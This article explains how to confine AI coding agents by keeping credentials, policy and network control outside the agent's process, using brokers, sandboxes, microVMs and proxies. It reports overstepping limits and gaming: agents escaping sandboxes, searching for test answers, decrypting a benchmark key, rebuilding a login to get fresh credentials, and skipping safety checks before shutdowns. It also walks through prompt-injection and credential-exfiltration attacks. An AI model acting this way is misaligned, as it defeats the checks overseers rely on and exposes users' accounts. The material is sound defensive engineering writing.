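# Enforcing an AI agent's permissions from outside its process: credential brokers, short-lived credentials and outbound network policy

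## Agent harnesses, their credentials, and what a compromised agent is

An agent harness is the program that calls a language model in a loop, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. The model itself only takes in and produces text. When a coding agent edits a file, runs a test suite or pushes a commit to a repository, the harness performs the action, using whatever files, network connections and accounts it can reach on the machine where it runs. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent harness.

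When a model goes wrong, the damage depends on what the programs around it can reach and on whether some component can block an action. One family of defences puts this control outside the agent's process. A separate service, called a credential broker, keeps the agent's credentials and controls their use. Any credentials that do reach the agent expire quickly, and a network relay blocks connections that the agent's task does not need.

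### One turn of the loop

A turn starts when the harness sends the model the user's instruction, the conversation so far and each available tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model replies with text that may contain a tool call, a structured request such as "run a shell command" with the command as the argument. The harness parses the call and checks it against its permission rules. In Claude Code, a rule can allow the call, block it or hold it until the user approves, according to Anthropic's secure deployment guide. Once a call is allowed, the harness executes it, appends the output (the contents of a file, say, or the error from a failed test) to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

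For most tool calls in coding work, the harness starts a new process, which is a running program together with its memory and open files. The operating system runs the process under a user account and lets it do anything that account may do, unless something narrows its access. A harness that a developer starts in a terminal runs as the developer. So does every shell command the harness starts, every test in the suite, and every script those tests call.

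### Where the credentials sit

A coding agent has to fetch issues, push branches, call cloud services and, through the harness, call the model. Nearly all of this requires credentials. A credential is data, such as a password, private key or token, that a program uses to prove to a service that it may act there. A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever presents it. An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer so that the customer's programs can call its API, the interface it offers to other software. Most API keys behave as bearer tokens, and many stay valid until someone revokes them.

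On a developer's machine, credentials usually sit in one of these places:

- Environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. A child process normally inherits its parent's variables, so a key that the harness needs for calling the model also reaches each shell command the harness runs, unless the harness strips it out first.
- Configuration files. Amazon's cloud command-line tool can keep its keys in plain text in `~/.aws/credentials`, and many projects have a file of passwords and keys right next to the code. Anthropic's guide warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials.
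- Command-line tools where the developer has already logged in. A developer logs in to GitHub's tool once and the tool stores a token. From then on, any process running as that developer can run the tool and act on GitHub with the developer's permissions. The token may well sit in the operating system's encrypted keychain, but that is little help here, because the tool fetches it on request and even has a subcommand that prints it.

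These arrangements are convenient, and they were more or less tolerable while a person chose each command. An agent chooses its commands at run time, based partly on text that strangers wrote. SC Media argues that most organisations still treat agents like service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people) and give them static API keys. Its example is an agent that processes expense reports with keys to an expense system, an approval workflow and an accounting database. The agent can use any function in those systems, whichever expense it is handling, and the log records only that the agent's account called the expenses API. Issuing one broad key and leaving it in place is a real problem, but SC Media goes a bit far in blaming API keys themselves, since many services let a customer limit what a key can do.

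This habit violates least privilege, an old principle in computer security that a program should have only the access its current task needs. One way to apply the principle is a sandbox, a confined environment in which the agent's tools and generated code run. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces the confinement by blocking anything outside the configured limits.

How much a sandbox protects depends on those limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Code's sandbox as allowing reads, allowing writes inside the workspace and denying network access by default. Under settings like these, a sandboxed command may still be able to read a credentials file in the developer's home directory, and then only the network rule stops it from sending the contents off the machine.

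### Three routes to compromise

A compromised agent is one whose actions no longer serve its user. The cause can be injected text, malicious code running beside the agent, or the agent's own misjudgement. A user who deliberately directs an agent to do harm is a different problem, because the agent is then doing what its user wants. Anthropic lists this as a separate category of risk.

Prompt injection is text in something the agent reads that the model treats as instructions. It works because tool output enters the same conversation as the user's request, and no hard rule inside the model stops it from treating that output as a request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, calls the attack agent hijacking when an attacker plants instructions in data an agent may read, causing it to do something harmful that its user never asked for. NIST's examples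 of such data include emails, websites and code repositories. *Comment and Control*, by infosecge, describes how researchers used GitHub comments to compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

Malicious instructions can also reach an agent through its user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of those runs. The employee meant no harm, and Claude did what its user had apparently asked. Anthropic commented that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

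An attacker who uses malicious code doesn't need to persuade the model. Many package managers let a package run its author's scripts during installation, and the model never reads those scripts. They run under the same user account as the harness, with access to the same files and often the same environment variables.

Claude Code had a weakness of this kind. A repository can contain a settings file with a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read that file at startup, before asking the developer whether to trust the folder, so an attacker's hook could run as soon as a developer opened a cloned repository to review a change. Anthropic received three reports of roughly this kind of flaw between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading a project's configuration.

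An agent can misjudge what it should do even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were running on and decrypted its answer key. Better models do not fully solve this problem. According to Anthropic, weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger models err less often but are better at finding ways around a restriction, especially one that nobody thought to write down.

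These routes call for different repairs, but they look the same at the execution layer, the part of the harness and the operating system that carries out actions. Suppose a process opens the credentials file and sends its contents to an outside address. An injected comment could have led the model to propose that command. A malicious package could have done it with no model involved. Or the model could have done it unprompted, for instance by posting its whole configuration to a public site while debugging a failed login. In each case the operating system receives requests to open a file and a connection from a process under the developer's account, and neither request includes the reason for it. If the action is a call to GitHub or a cloud provider, the service receives a valid token and accepts it. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out,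 the log shows only a successful, authorised API call.

The harness has more information than the operating system because it holds the conversation. A classifier can compare a proposed command with what the user asked for. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or stops commands in place of the user, and by Anthropic's count it stops roughly 83% of overeager actions and lets the rest through. Such a comparison would have found no mismatch in the phishing exercise, because the user had typed the instruction, and it would find none with the malicious package, where the only tool call is an ordinary installation. A rule such as "no process in this sandbox can open this file" applies in all of these cases because it does not depend on motive.

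### How often injection succeeds

Developers train their models to resist prompt injection, and the best models now withstand most attempts. Gray Swan, a company that runs each new model through its own benchmarks and pays members of the public to find new attacks, publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, as of December 2026, the most resistant model in the tracker was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which hidden instructions compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and host.

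Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, of 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15. (The July and December figures probably come from different versions of the test, so they are weak evidence of which model is better.) Fifteen independent attempts at 0.2% each would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3%. The measured 2.0% is a little lower, but repeated attempts clearly improve the attacker's chances, and an attacker who can comment on a public issue can post fifteen comments about as easily as one.

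The setting matters even more. For Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the same attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. The coding result is encouraging, but it comes from one constrained environment, and the GitHub comments and the phishing email both worked on coding agents in ordinary use. Anyone deciding which credentials to give an agent should probably assume that, if it reads enough text from strangers, it will eventually follow instructions in some of it.

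### A coding agent with three credentials

Take a coding agent whose user asks it to fix a bug in one repository. The agent has to read the issue that describes the bug, change the code, install the project's packages, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the code. The harness runs on the developer's machine, under the developer's account, with no sandbox and no restriction on the network. It starts with three credentials:

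- a developer token, stored by the GitHub command-line tool, that can write to 200 repositories
- a key to the company's staging cloud, where engineers try out changes before release, in a configuration file in the home directory
- an API key for the language model, in an environment variable

All of them are standing credentials, which stay valid whether or not a task needs them. The task involves one repository, so the token gives access to 199 repositories that the task doesn't need.

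The agent fetches the issue and its comments. A stranger has posted a comment that looks like help with reproducing the bug. In it, the stranger asks whoever works on the issue to first gather some "diagnostic" files, upload them to an address and then apply a small change to the company's other repositories. The model treats these instructions as part of its task, and from that point the agent is compromised. Its next tool calls are well-formed and run under the right account, and the developer may notice nothing odd because the agent can still fix the bug and open the pull request as asked.

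What the attacker gains depends on the answers to four separate questions, and a safe answer to one does not guarantee safe answers to the others. For example, an agent that cannot read the GitHub token can still push code through the tool that holds it.

- Can the agent read a reusable secret? At the start it can read all three: one shell command prints the environment variables, another prints the file, and the GitHub tool prints its own token. Once the attacker has a copy, the attacker no longer needs the agent.
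- Can it send anything out? With an open network, it can send the secrets, or the company's source code, to any address on the internet.
- What can it do with the authority its user gave it? It can push commits to any of the 200 repositories that accept direct pushes, change or delete whatever the staging key covers, and run up charges on the model account, all without copying a single secret.
- For how long? Closing the terminal stops the agent, but the credentials go on working, for the developer and for anyone with a copy, until somebody notices and revokes them.

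## Why the guard should run outside the agent's process

Suppose the developer in this example adds a rule to the harness that no command may open the file with the staging key. The harness then checks each tool call against the rule before carrying it out. This check is a guard, a component that allows or refuses an agent's action, and a guard is only useful if it can enforce its refusals. This one is easy to bypass. The harness keeps its rules in a settings file that the developer's account can edit, and every command the agent runs uses that account, so a package's install script can delete the rule. The script can also open the key file directly, because the harness checks the command that starts the installation but can't control what the script does afterwards.

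### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force asked a panel of specialists how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel's report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), concentrates on the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to subvert the operating system's controls. Keeping outsiders off the computer does not stop this user. Anderson argued that if users can run their own programs, the defence has to be in whatever controls the execution of those programs. A compromised coding agent is in much the same position as the malicious user, since it has a valid account and can write and run programs.

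The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list works like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof. Anderson considered this self-evident: if someone can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand, nobody can vouch for its decisions.
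- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to be tamper-proof and analysable themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system did something on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't work either, because GCOS III had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The system also failed to resist tampering, since several teams of testers had already broken in.

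In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the requirement of constant invocation into complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They included access during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they warned designers to be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The flaw in Claude Code that let a repository's hook run before the trust prompt was a gap at startup. A harness that stores "the user allowed this script" relies on an outdated check if the agent can rewrite the script after approval.

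Saltzer and Schroeder also described how a guard can be protected. In their example, a hardware register holds the limits of the memory the current program may use. Only a supervisor program can change the register, and the supervisor keeps its own table of limits in memory that user programs cannot reach. The barrier that keeps users away from each other's data therefore also keeps them away from the guard. No such barrier separates a permission rule inside a harness from the programs the harness starts.

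### From the three requirements to the agent's process

The case for moving the guard out has three premises:

1. The agent's process runs text and code that an attacker can influence.
2. Code can read, change, stop or avoid whatever shares its memory, its files or its user account.
3. A guard that an attacker can change or stop is not tamper-proof, and a guard that an attacker can avoid is not always invoked.

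If all three hold, a guard inside the agent's process cannot be a reference monitor, however well its programmers wrote it.

In the first premise, "process" means the harness together with everything it starts. An injected comment may lead to a harmful tool call, but the text alone doesn't change the harness's code or rules. The risk to them arises when a tool call starts other programs under the harness's account.

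Some agents can therefore reasonably keep their guard inside their own process. Anderson allowed a similar exception for a database query system that checks its own users' requests. Such a system could be secure on the machines of the day if its users could only run queries, not write programs, and nobody had planted a back door in the underlying software. By the same reasoning, an agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds up to a fixed amount can keep its limits in the harness's code. A coding agent needs its guard outside because running new programs is most of its job.

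The second premise also has an exception, the inlined reference monitor. This is a guard that a tool inserts into the code of the program it controls, so the two share one process. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) describes a system that does this by modifying a program before it runs, with prototypes for Intel processors and for Java. The checks run faster than an outside guard's because the computer doesn't have to switch between processes, and they can refer to events inside the program that aren't visible to the operating system.

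A guard inside the agent's process can be sound if something verifies the program first. In one technique, software fault isolation, a verifier checks the finished machine code and accepts only programs that use a restricted subset of instructions. This restriction ensures that the program cannot read or write outside the memory region assigned to it, but a bug in the verifier could let a hostile program through. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) addresses that risk for Lightweight Fault Isolation, a system that runs on ARM64 processors. It gives a formal proof that no program the verifier accepts can read or write memory outside its region.

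So a guard can sometimes share a process with untrusted code safely, but this exception doesn't cover the hooks in today's agent harnesses. It requires a verifier that examines all of the untrusted code before any of it runs, and that the code cannot alter. A coding agent writes shell scripts, downloads compiled programs and installs packages, and the harness normally doesn't verify any of them this way. Verification also has to cover every route to a protected operation. *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor* (2008) notes that complete mediation is fairly easy to show when the monitor is part of the execution system, and harder when a tool embeds it in the application, because modern programming languages offer so many indirect ways to call a function. A platform could in principle compile everything an agent runs into a verified form, but until one does, the second premise holds for ordinary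 coding agents.

### What each position still shares with the agent

The guard positions below are listed by their distance from the agent's process, nearest first. In every one, the guard still shares something with the agent.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never upload customer data", isn't separate from the agent it is meant to restrict. The model reads it in the same conversation as the attacker's text, and if the model ignores it, nothing blocks the upload. Instructions influence what models do, often strongly, but they don't enforce permissions.

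A hook inside the harness can run before a tool call and block it. The hook shares memory with the harness, and shares files and a user account with every program the harness starts. It also checks only tool calls, so once it has allowed the command that runs the tests, it cannot control which files the tests open.

Running the guard in a separate process gives it its own memory, but that alone offers limited protection. If the guard and the agent share a user account, a hostile script can usually end the guard's process, replace its program file or edit its configuration. Running the guard under a separate account prevents this, as long as the agent's account has no administrator rights. Even then, the guard cannot restrict a program that never calls it.

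The kernel, the core of the operating system, can supply that power because programs have to go through it to open a file or a network connection. Claude Code's sandbox relies on the kernel in this way on macOS and Linux. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work inside the boundary largely without interruption. One weakness is that a command in the sandbox still shares the kernel with its guard. A less obvious one is that a Claude Code process outside the sandbox decides, command by command, whether to apply the restrictions. Anthropic warns that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without them.

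A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and network, but every container on a machine normally uses the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let code in a container take over the host, along with any guard that runs there. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, far too many to meet Anderson's standard of a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, even though any one machine uses only part of it. A program called gVisor reduces the exposure by handling most of a container's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs on claude.ai.

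A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. Code that takes over this inner kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine among virtual machines. The microVM and the host still share the hardware, the hypervisor and any folder that the host makes available inside. Even with this separation, it matters where each control runs. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work outside the inner kernel and would still hold if an agent gained full administrator rights inside the machine. The other four lack this protection because the inner kernel enforces them. A drawback for companies is that security software that watches employees' computers can't see into the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export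 event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

A guard on another machine is harder to tamper with because it shares only a network connection with the agent. For example, GitHub's servers check what a token permits, and an ordinary process in the agent's sandbox cannot edit the code that does the checking. But a remote guard can also be easier to avoid, because it can check only the actions that reach it. Deleting a local file sends nothing to GitHub, and a company's own policy server receives a network request only if something closer to the agent forces the traffic through it. A remote guard therefore needs a local barrier that blocks every other route out of the sandbox.

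### Where the harness sits

Whether the guard runs outside the harness and whether the harness runs outside the sandbox are separate choices, though people often describe all of these arrangements as "running the agent in a sandbox". If a developer starts a whole harness in a container and sets network rules on the host, the guard is outside the harness and the harness is inside the sandbox. If a developer instead runs the harness on a laptop and sends only shell commands into the container, the harness is outside the sandbox, but its permission rules may still be ordinary code inside the harness.

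If the harness runs inside the sandbox, a malicious package there may be able to read the conversation, change the harness's rules and take any key the harness holds, although the outer barrier still limits where the package can go next. Running the harness outside the sandbox puts its memory, rules and keys out of the package's reach. The drawback is that the harness, which handles text from strangers, then has the host's authority, and any tool it runs itself, instead of sending it to the sandbox, is unconfined.

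Anthropic has tried both arrangements in Cowork. At first the agent's loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork became unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It judged the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network. That seems right for code that Claude writes, but the judgement doesn't cover local MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic moved these to the host too, where they run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

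### How Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates failures in cloud systems and can act on them. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) In August 2026, after running it in production for a year, Microsoft described how it had rebuilt the agent following several incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

In the first design, the harness, its credentials, the tools and the code the model wrote all ran on one machine. Microsoft had taken this layout from coding assistants, where a person is usually watching. During an early test of creating pull requests, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The harness was supposed to fetch credentials and determine what authority came with them, but the agent inspected the harness's source code, reconstructed the login process and prompted a researcher to complete it.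 It then saved the new credentials, including one for renewing its access, in its own files for later use.

Nothing separated the code that the agent ran from the machinery that issued its credentials. Two common safeguards, a short-lived token and human involvement, did not help. The token's expiry set off the episode, and the researcher completed the login. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the process would not have closed the gap, because an agent that shares a machine with a policy hook can inspect, modify, kill or bypass it.

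Microsoft says the incident happened because the agent could read the harness's source. Hiding the source would be a weak fix by itself, since large services publish their login procedures and a model may already know them. Saltzer and Schroeder argued more generally in 1975 that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. A sounder fix prevents the agent from completing the exchange and storing the result, even if it knows the procedure.

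The shared machine also gave the agent an open network connection. Microsoft asked the agent to interpret a screenshot, but the agent had no tool for viewing images, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. This broke the instructions in its prompt, but nothing blocked the connection.

In the new design, the model's reasoning loop and the harness stay in a trusted runtime. Each agent's tools and the code its model writes run in a separate microVM, which connects to the runtime through a narrow interface. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because containers share the host's kernel. Inside its microVM, the agent can install packages, start processes and inspect any file. The components that set up the microVM, provide tools, apply policy and handle credentials share no filesystem with it. The platform's own secrets also stay outside,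 and a boundary that the model can't modify blocks outbound connections by default. Tools that need to log in receive single-use placeholders, which a proxy outside the microVM exchanges for real credentials.

Microsoft says that an expired token no longer gives the agent a chance to build its own login. That probably depends on the outbound rules as well as the placeholders. If the microVM could reach GitHub's login pages freely, an agent could still ask a helpful person to approve a new session. Microsoft is also describing its own product, and it gives no failure rates from before and after the change. The incidents it describes are the useful evidence, because they show in some detail how an agent gets past a guard that runs on the same machine.

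In the rebuilt system, Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another execution channel, which bypassed the hooks. The coding agent with three credentials could easily have the same problem. A rule against `git push` to other repositories doesn't block changes made through GitHub's own command-line tool or a short script that sends the request directly, and nobody can list every command that might change a repository. Complete mediation means checking access to the object itself, here the repository, and the different routes to it come together only at the network boundary and at GitHub. A guard in either place can allow the one repository that the task needs and refuse the other 199, whichever program makes the request. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a system should refuse access by default and list what it permits,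 because a mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate and people soon notice.

Microsoft also closed a gap in which an MCP server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it. The protocol had no way to detect the change. A guard outside the agent will enforce an approval even if it is outdated.

### Managed Agents and OpenShell

Anthropic reached a design similar to Microsoft's from a different starting point. Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for agents that work on long tasks. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in a single container. This made file edits simple, but when a container failed, the session was lost, and engineers had to open a shell in a container that often held customer data to find the cause.

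The single container also put credentials next to untrusted code. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Anthropic saw narrowing what the tokens permit as an obvious mitigation, but one that relies on guessing what Claude cannot do with a limited token. Such guesses become less reliable as models improve, so Anthropic decided to make the tokens unreachable from the sandbox.

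The harness now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. If a container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can ask for a new container. The harness doesn't hold the credentials for external tools either. A separate proxy fetches them from a vault and makes the call. A flaw in the harness would therefore expose less than if the harness held those credentials, which matters because the harness handles all the text the agent reads.

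With this separation, the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90%, because the model can start without waiting for a container. Anthropic saved this much time because every session previously had to wait for a container, whether it needed one or not. A developer who moves a local harness's commands into a virtual machine is unlikely to see the same improvement.

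OpenShell, an open-source runtime from NVIDIA, instead runs an entire existing harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, inside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's documentation, two components control the harness. A gateway, on the user's machine or on a cluster, stores the policies and makes authorisation decisions. A supervisor inside each sandbox fetches the policy from the gateway, then launches the agent as a restricted child process.

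The supervisor uses Landlock, a security module in the Linux kernel, to limit the agent to the files and folders that the policy lists. It uses seccomp, another kernel feature, to block dangerous requests to the kernel. It sends ordinary network traffic through a proxy that checks the destination, the program making the connection and, where the policy has rules for it, the content of the request. The file and process restrictions stay fixed until the user recreates the sandbox. The gateway can update network rules and credentials while the agent runs, and if an update fails, the supervisor keeps the last configuration that worked.

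NVIDIA says that enforcing security policy outside the agent's process puts the policy out of the agent's reach, and the security company Trend Micro agrees that actions should be evaluated there. But Trend Micro slightly overstates the design in describing OpenShell as intercepting every tool call at the kernel level. The kernel handles operations on files, processes and connections, not tool calls as such, and a separate proxy program applies the detailed network rules.

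Running the guard outside the agent's process also isolates it less than running it outside the sandbox. The supervisor runs in the same container or virtual machine as the agent and receives credentials from the gateway. An agent that compromised their shared kernel could probably reach both the supervisor and those credentials. In a container, that kernel is also the host's. With OpenShell's microVM option, it would be only the virtual machine's own kernel, and the hypervisor would still separate the agent from the gateway.

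Each placement of the harness protects something that the other leaves exposed. OpenShell's restrictions still apply when the harness has a flaw, such as the hook that ran before Claude Code's trust prompt, so a user can confine a harness without trusting its programmers. However, a malicious package running beside the harness may be able to alter the harness's own checks. In the Microsoft and Anthropic designs, those checks are safe from code in the sandbox, but the harness itself has to be trustworthy, which is easier to accept for an operator who wrote it than for one who downloaded it.

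### What hooks inside the harness are still good for

A request doesn't include the reason for it, so an outside guard can't distinguish a push that fixes a bug from one that adds a back door to the same branch. Microsoft had a similar case with an agent that was instructed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which the shutdown had been safe. No boundary failed, since the agent had the authority to shut the machine down, and a guard that checked only authority would have allowed it.

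A hook in the harness has access to the conversation, so it can hold an action for approval if it looks out of place. It can also record the agent's stated reason next to the action, which helps anyone who investigates later. A refusal from a hook is also more useful to an honest agent, because its message can give the reason, such as a project rule against changing a folder, and name the person to ask. The kernel returns only "permission denied", which a capable model may treat as an obstacle to work around.

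These are good reasons to keep hooks, and hooks are much stronger when the harness runs outside the sandbox, because code in the sandbox can no longer edit them. But a hook can still check only what passes through the harness. If it uses a model to judge an action's purpose, the attacker may have written the text that model is given. A team can use hooks for project rules, explanations and early warnings, where an occasional miss is tolerable. A rule that has to hold against hostile code, such as "nothing in this sandbox may read the staging key", should be enforced outside the agent's process.

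To follow that rule, the developer can move the coding agent's commands into a microVM and leave all three credentials on the host, where no package or test script can read them. But the agent still has to push its fix to GitHub from inside the microVM, and GitHub will not accept the push without a valid credential.

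## Using a credential without holding it: how a broker works

GitHub checks the credential for a push when the request arrives, so the credential does not have to be in the microVM where the request starts. A credential broker can therefore keep it outside the microVM and still let programs inside use it.

A broker lets an agent use a credential without possessing it. A program possesses a credential if it can read it, and therefore copy it. It uses a credential if a service accepts its request because of that credential. An attacker with a copy of the developer's GitHub token can use it without the agent. If the agent can only use the token through a broker, the attacker has to keep sending requests through the agent, and the broker can check, log and stop each one.

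### ssh-agent and factotum

Developers have relied on this separation for decades. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, lets users authenticate by signing data with a private key, and the server checks the signature against the matching public key. A helper program called ssh-agent (unrelated to AI agents) holds the private key in its own process. When git connects to a server over SSH, the SSH client passes the data to ssh-agent through a local socket and gets a signature back. No request through the socket returns the private key.

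Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs, extended the idea to many login protocols. Its factotum process held a user's keys and passwords and carried out the user's side of each login. To log in, a mail program only relayed messages between factotum and the mail server, so it needed neither the password nor any code for the login protocol. But some protocols send the password itself, and for those, factotum had to give the password to the program.

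Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolated environments on a developer's machine, still uses ssh-agent in this way. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Sandboxes forwards the developer's ssh-agent into the sandbox by default, but a kit (the package that configures a sandbox) in the newest format has to request this. Processes in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy a private key. A malicious package running in the sandbox can still log in to any server that accepts the developer's key, if the network rules allow the connection. It can also sign commits as the developer, and those signatures stay valid after the sandbox is gone.

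An SSH signature proves possession of a key without revealing it, but a bearer token must be sent in the request itself, so the program that completes the request must have the token. Either the broker completes the request, or the agent receives a token that is less useful to a thief.

### The three models in CB4A

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes both of these arrangements and a weaker third one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Hartman submitted version 00 as an individual on 29 March 2026. As of late August, no part of the IETF had adopted it. It reached the six-month limit for drafts and expired on 30 September, apparently without a successor. The draft is one specialist's proposal, not a standard, and it reports no measurements from a working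 system, but its three models cover most of what brokers do.

In the first model, credential injection, the agent sends its request to a proxy that the broker runs. The proxy checks which session the request belongs to, adds the real credential, forwards the request to the service and returns the response. The agent holds at most a session token that only the broker accepts. Anyone who steals that token would still need to reach the broker, and an operator can restrict the broker to connections from the sandbox. This keeps the service credential from leaking, but the agent can still make any request the broker allows and leak anything the service returns.

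In the second model, token minting, the broker obtains a narrow, short-lived credential and hands it to the agent, which then calls the service directly. Hartman sets out the steps:

1. The agent submits a signed form naming the service, the action, the resource and the lifetime it wants. One example requests permission to post in a single Slack channel for 60 seconds.
2. A policy component, which has no access to credentials, compares the form with its rules and with the agent's past behaviour. It approves the request, refuses it or refers it to a person.
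3. A separate delivery component, which acts only on signed approvals, takes the long-lived credential from a vault (an encrypted store for secrets). It uses this to obtain the short-lived token and then wipes the long-lived credential from memory.
4. The agent receives the token and uses it until it expires.

The form has a field for the agent's reason, but the policy component must ignore it because a compromised agent could write whatever reason was most likely to get approval. Investigators can read the reason afterwards.

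With minting, the agent holds a real credential. Anyone who copies it can use it until it expires, unless the broker has tied it to a private key they don't have. In an overview, Hartman promises that an agent never holds real credentials. This is true of injection but not of minting, which Hartman recommends as the primary model.

The third model is for services that offer only long-lived keys. The broker gives the agent the actual key and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends or after a fixed period. Until then, anyone with a leaked copy can do everything the key permits. If the revocation fails, the copy keeps working indefinitely. Revoking a key also cuts off every other program that uses it, so in practice each task needs its own key. Hartman advises against this model for anything new and would flag each use in the audit log.

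### One `git push` through an injecting proxy

Suppose the coding agent has fixed the bug and committed the change to a branch called `fix-login`. Its commands run in a microVM, a broker outside the microVM holds the GitHub token, and the repository's address begins with `https://github.com`. The agent now runs `git push`.

**Placeholder.** Over HTTPS, git needs a username and a password, and GitHub accepts a token as the password. Instead of the token, the sandbox contains a placeholder, a value that stands for the credential and is useless without the broker. Docker uses `proxy-managed`. Cloud sessions of Claude Code on the web run in virtual machines that Anthropic hosts. There, two variables that normally contain a GitHub token contain `proxy-injected`, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. If the user sets those variables to a real token, it enters the virtual machine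 unchanged, and any command there can read it.

The microVM's only network route out is through the proxy. A program that has only the placeholder needs the proxy anyway, because if git connected to GitHub directly, it would present the placeholder and GitHub would refuse the push. The route has to be compulsory because a malicious program might have found another credential, which it could otherwise use without any check.

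Git encrypts its traffic with TLS, the protocol behind `https`, and a proxy can't change a header inside an encrypted stream. An intercepting proxy therefore poses as GitHub. It presents a certificate for `github.com` from a local certificate authority, a private issuer that the operator has configured programs in the sandbox to trust. Git accepts the certificate and sends an encrypted request that the proxy can decrypt. The proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real GitHub and checks GitHub's own certificate. The authority's private key has to stay outside the sandbox because anyone holding it could impersonate any website to the programs inside.

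Git can also work through a proxy without interception. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the git client in a Claude Code cloud session logs in to the proxy with a scoped credential made for that purpose. When a client connects to the proxy explicitly, the proxy doesn't need to present a certificate in GitHub's name.

**Policy check.** A git push consists of at least two requests. Git first asks for the repository's current branches, then uploads the new commits with a line for each branch the push would change. The repository's name is in the URL, so any proxy that can read the request can check it. The branch's name is in the body of the upload request, so a proxy has to parse git's own format to find it.

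Proxies differ in how much of this they check. In an example from NVIDIA, OpenShell's proxy checks the type of request. Its policy lets an agent read through GitHub's API but blocks write requests and `git push`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's proxy inspects the push itself and rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything that isn't a branch.

Git encodes the username and password in Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and sends the result in a header called `Authorization`. Anyone can decode it, but a proxy that only searched for the placeholder's original text would not find it. Docker's proxy instead replaces the whole header. Schmid's *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* takes a similar approach for Google's Gemini agents, in which the developer's own program encodes the real token in advance, outside the sandbox.

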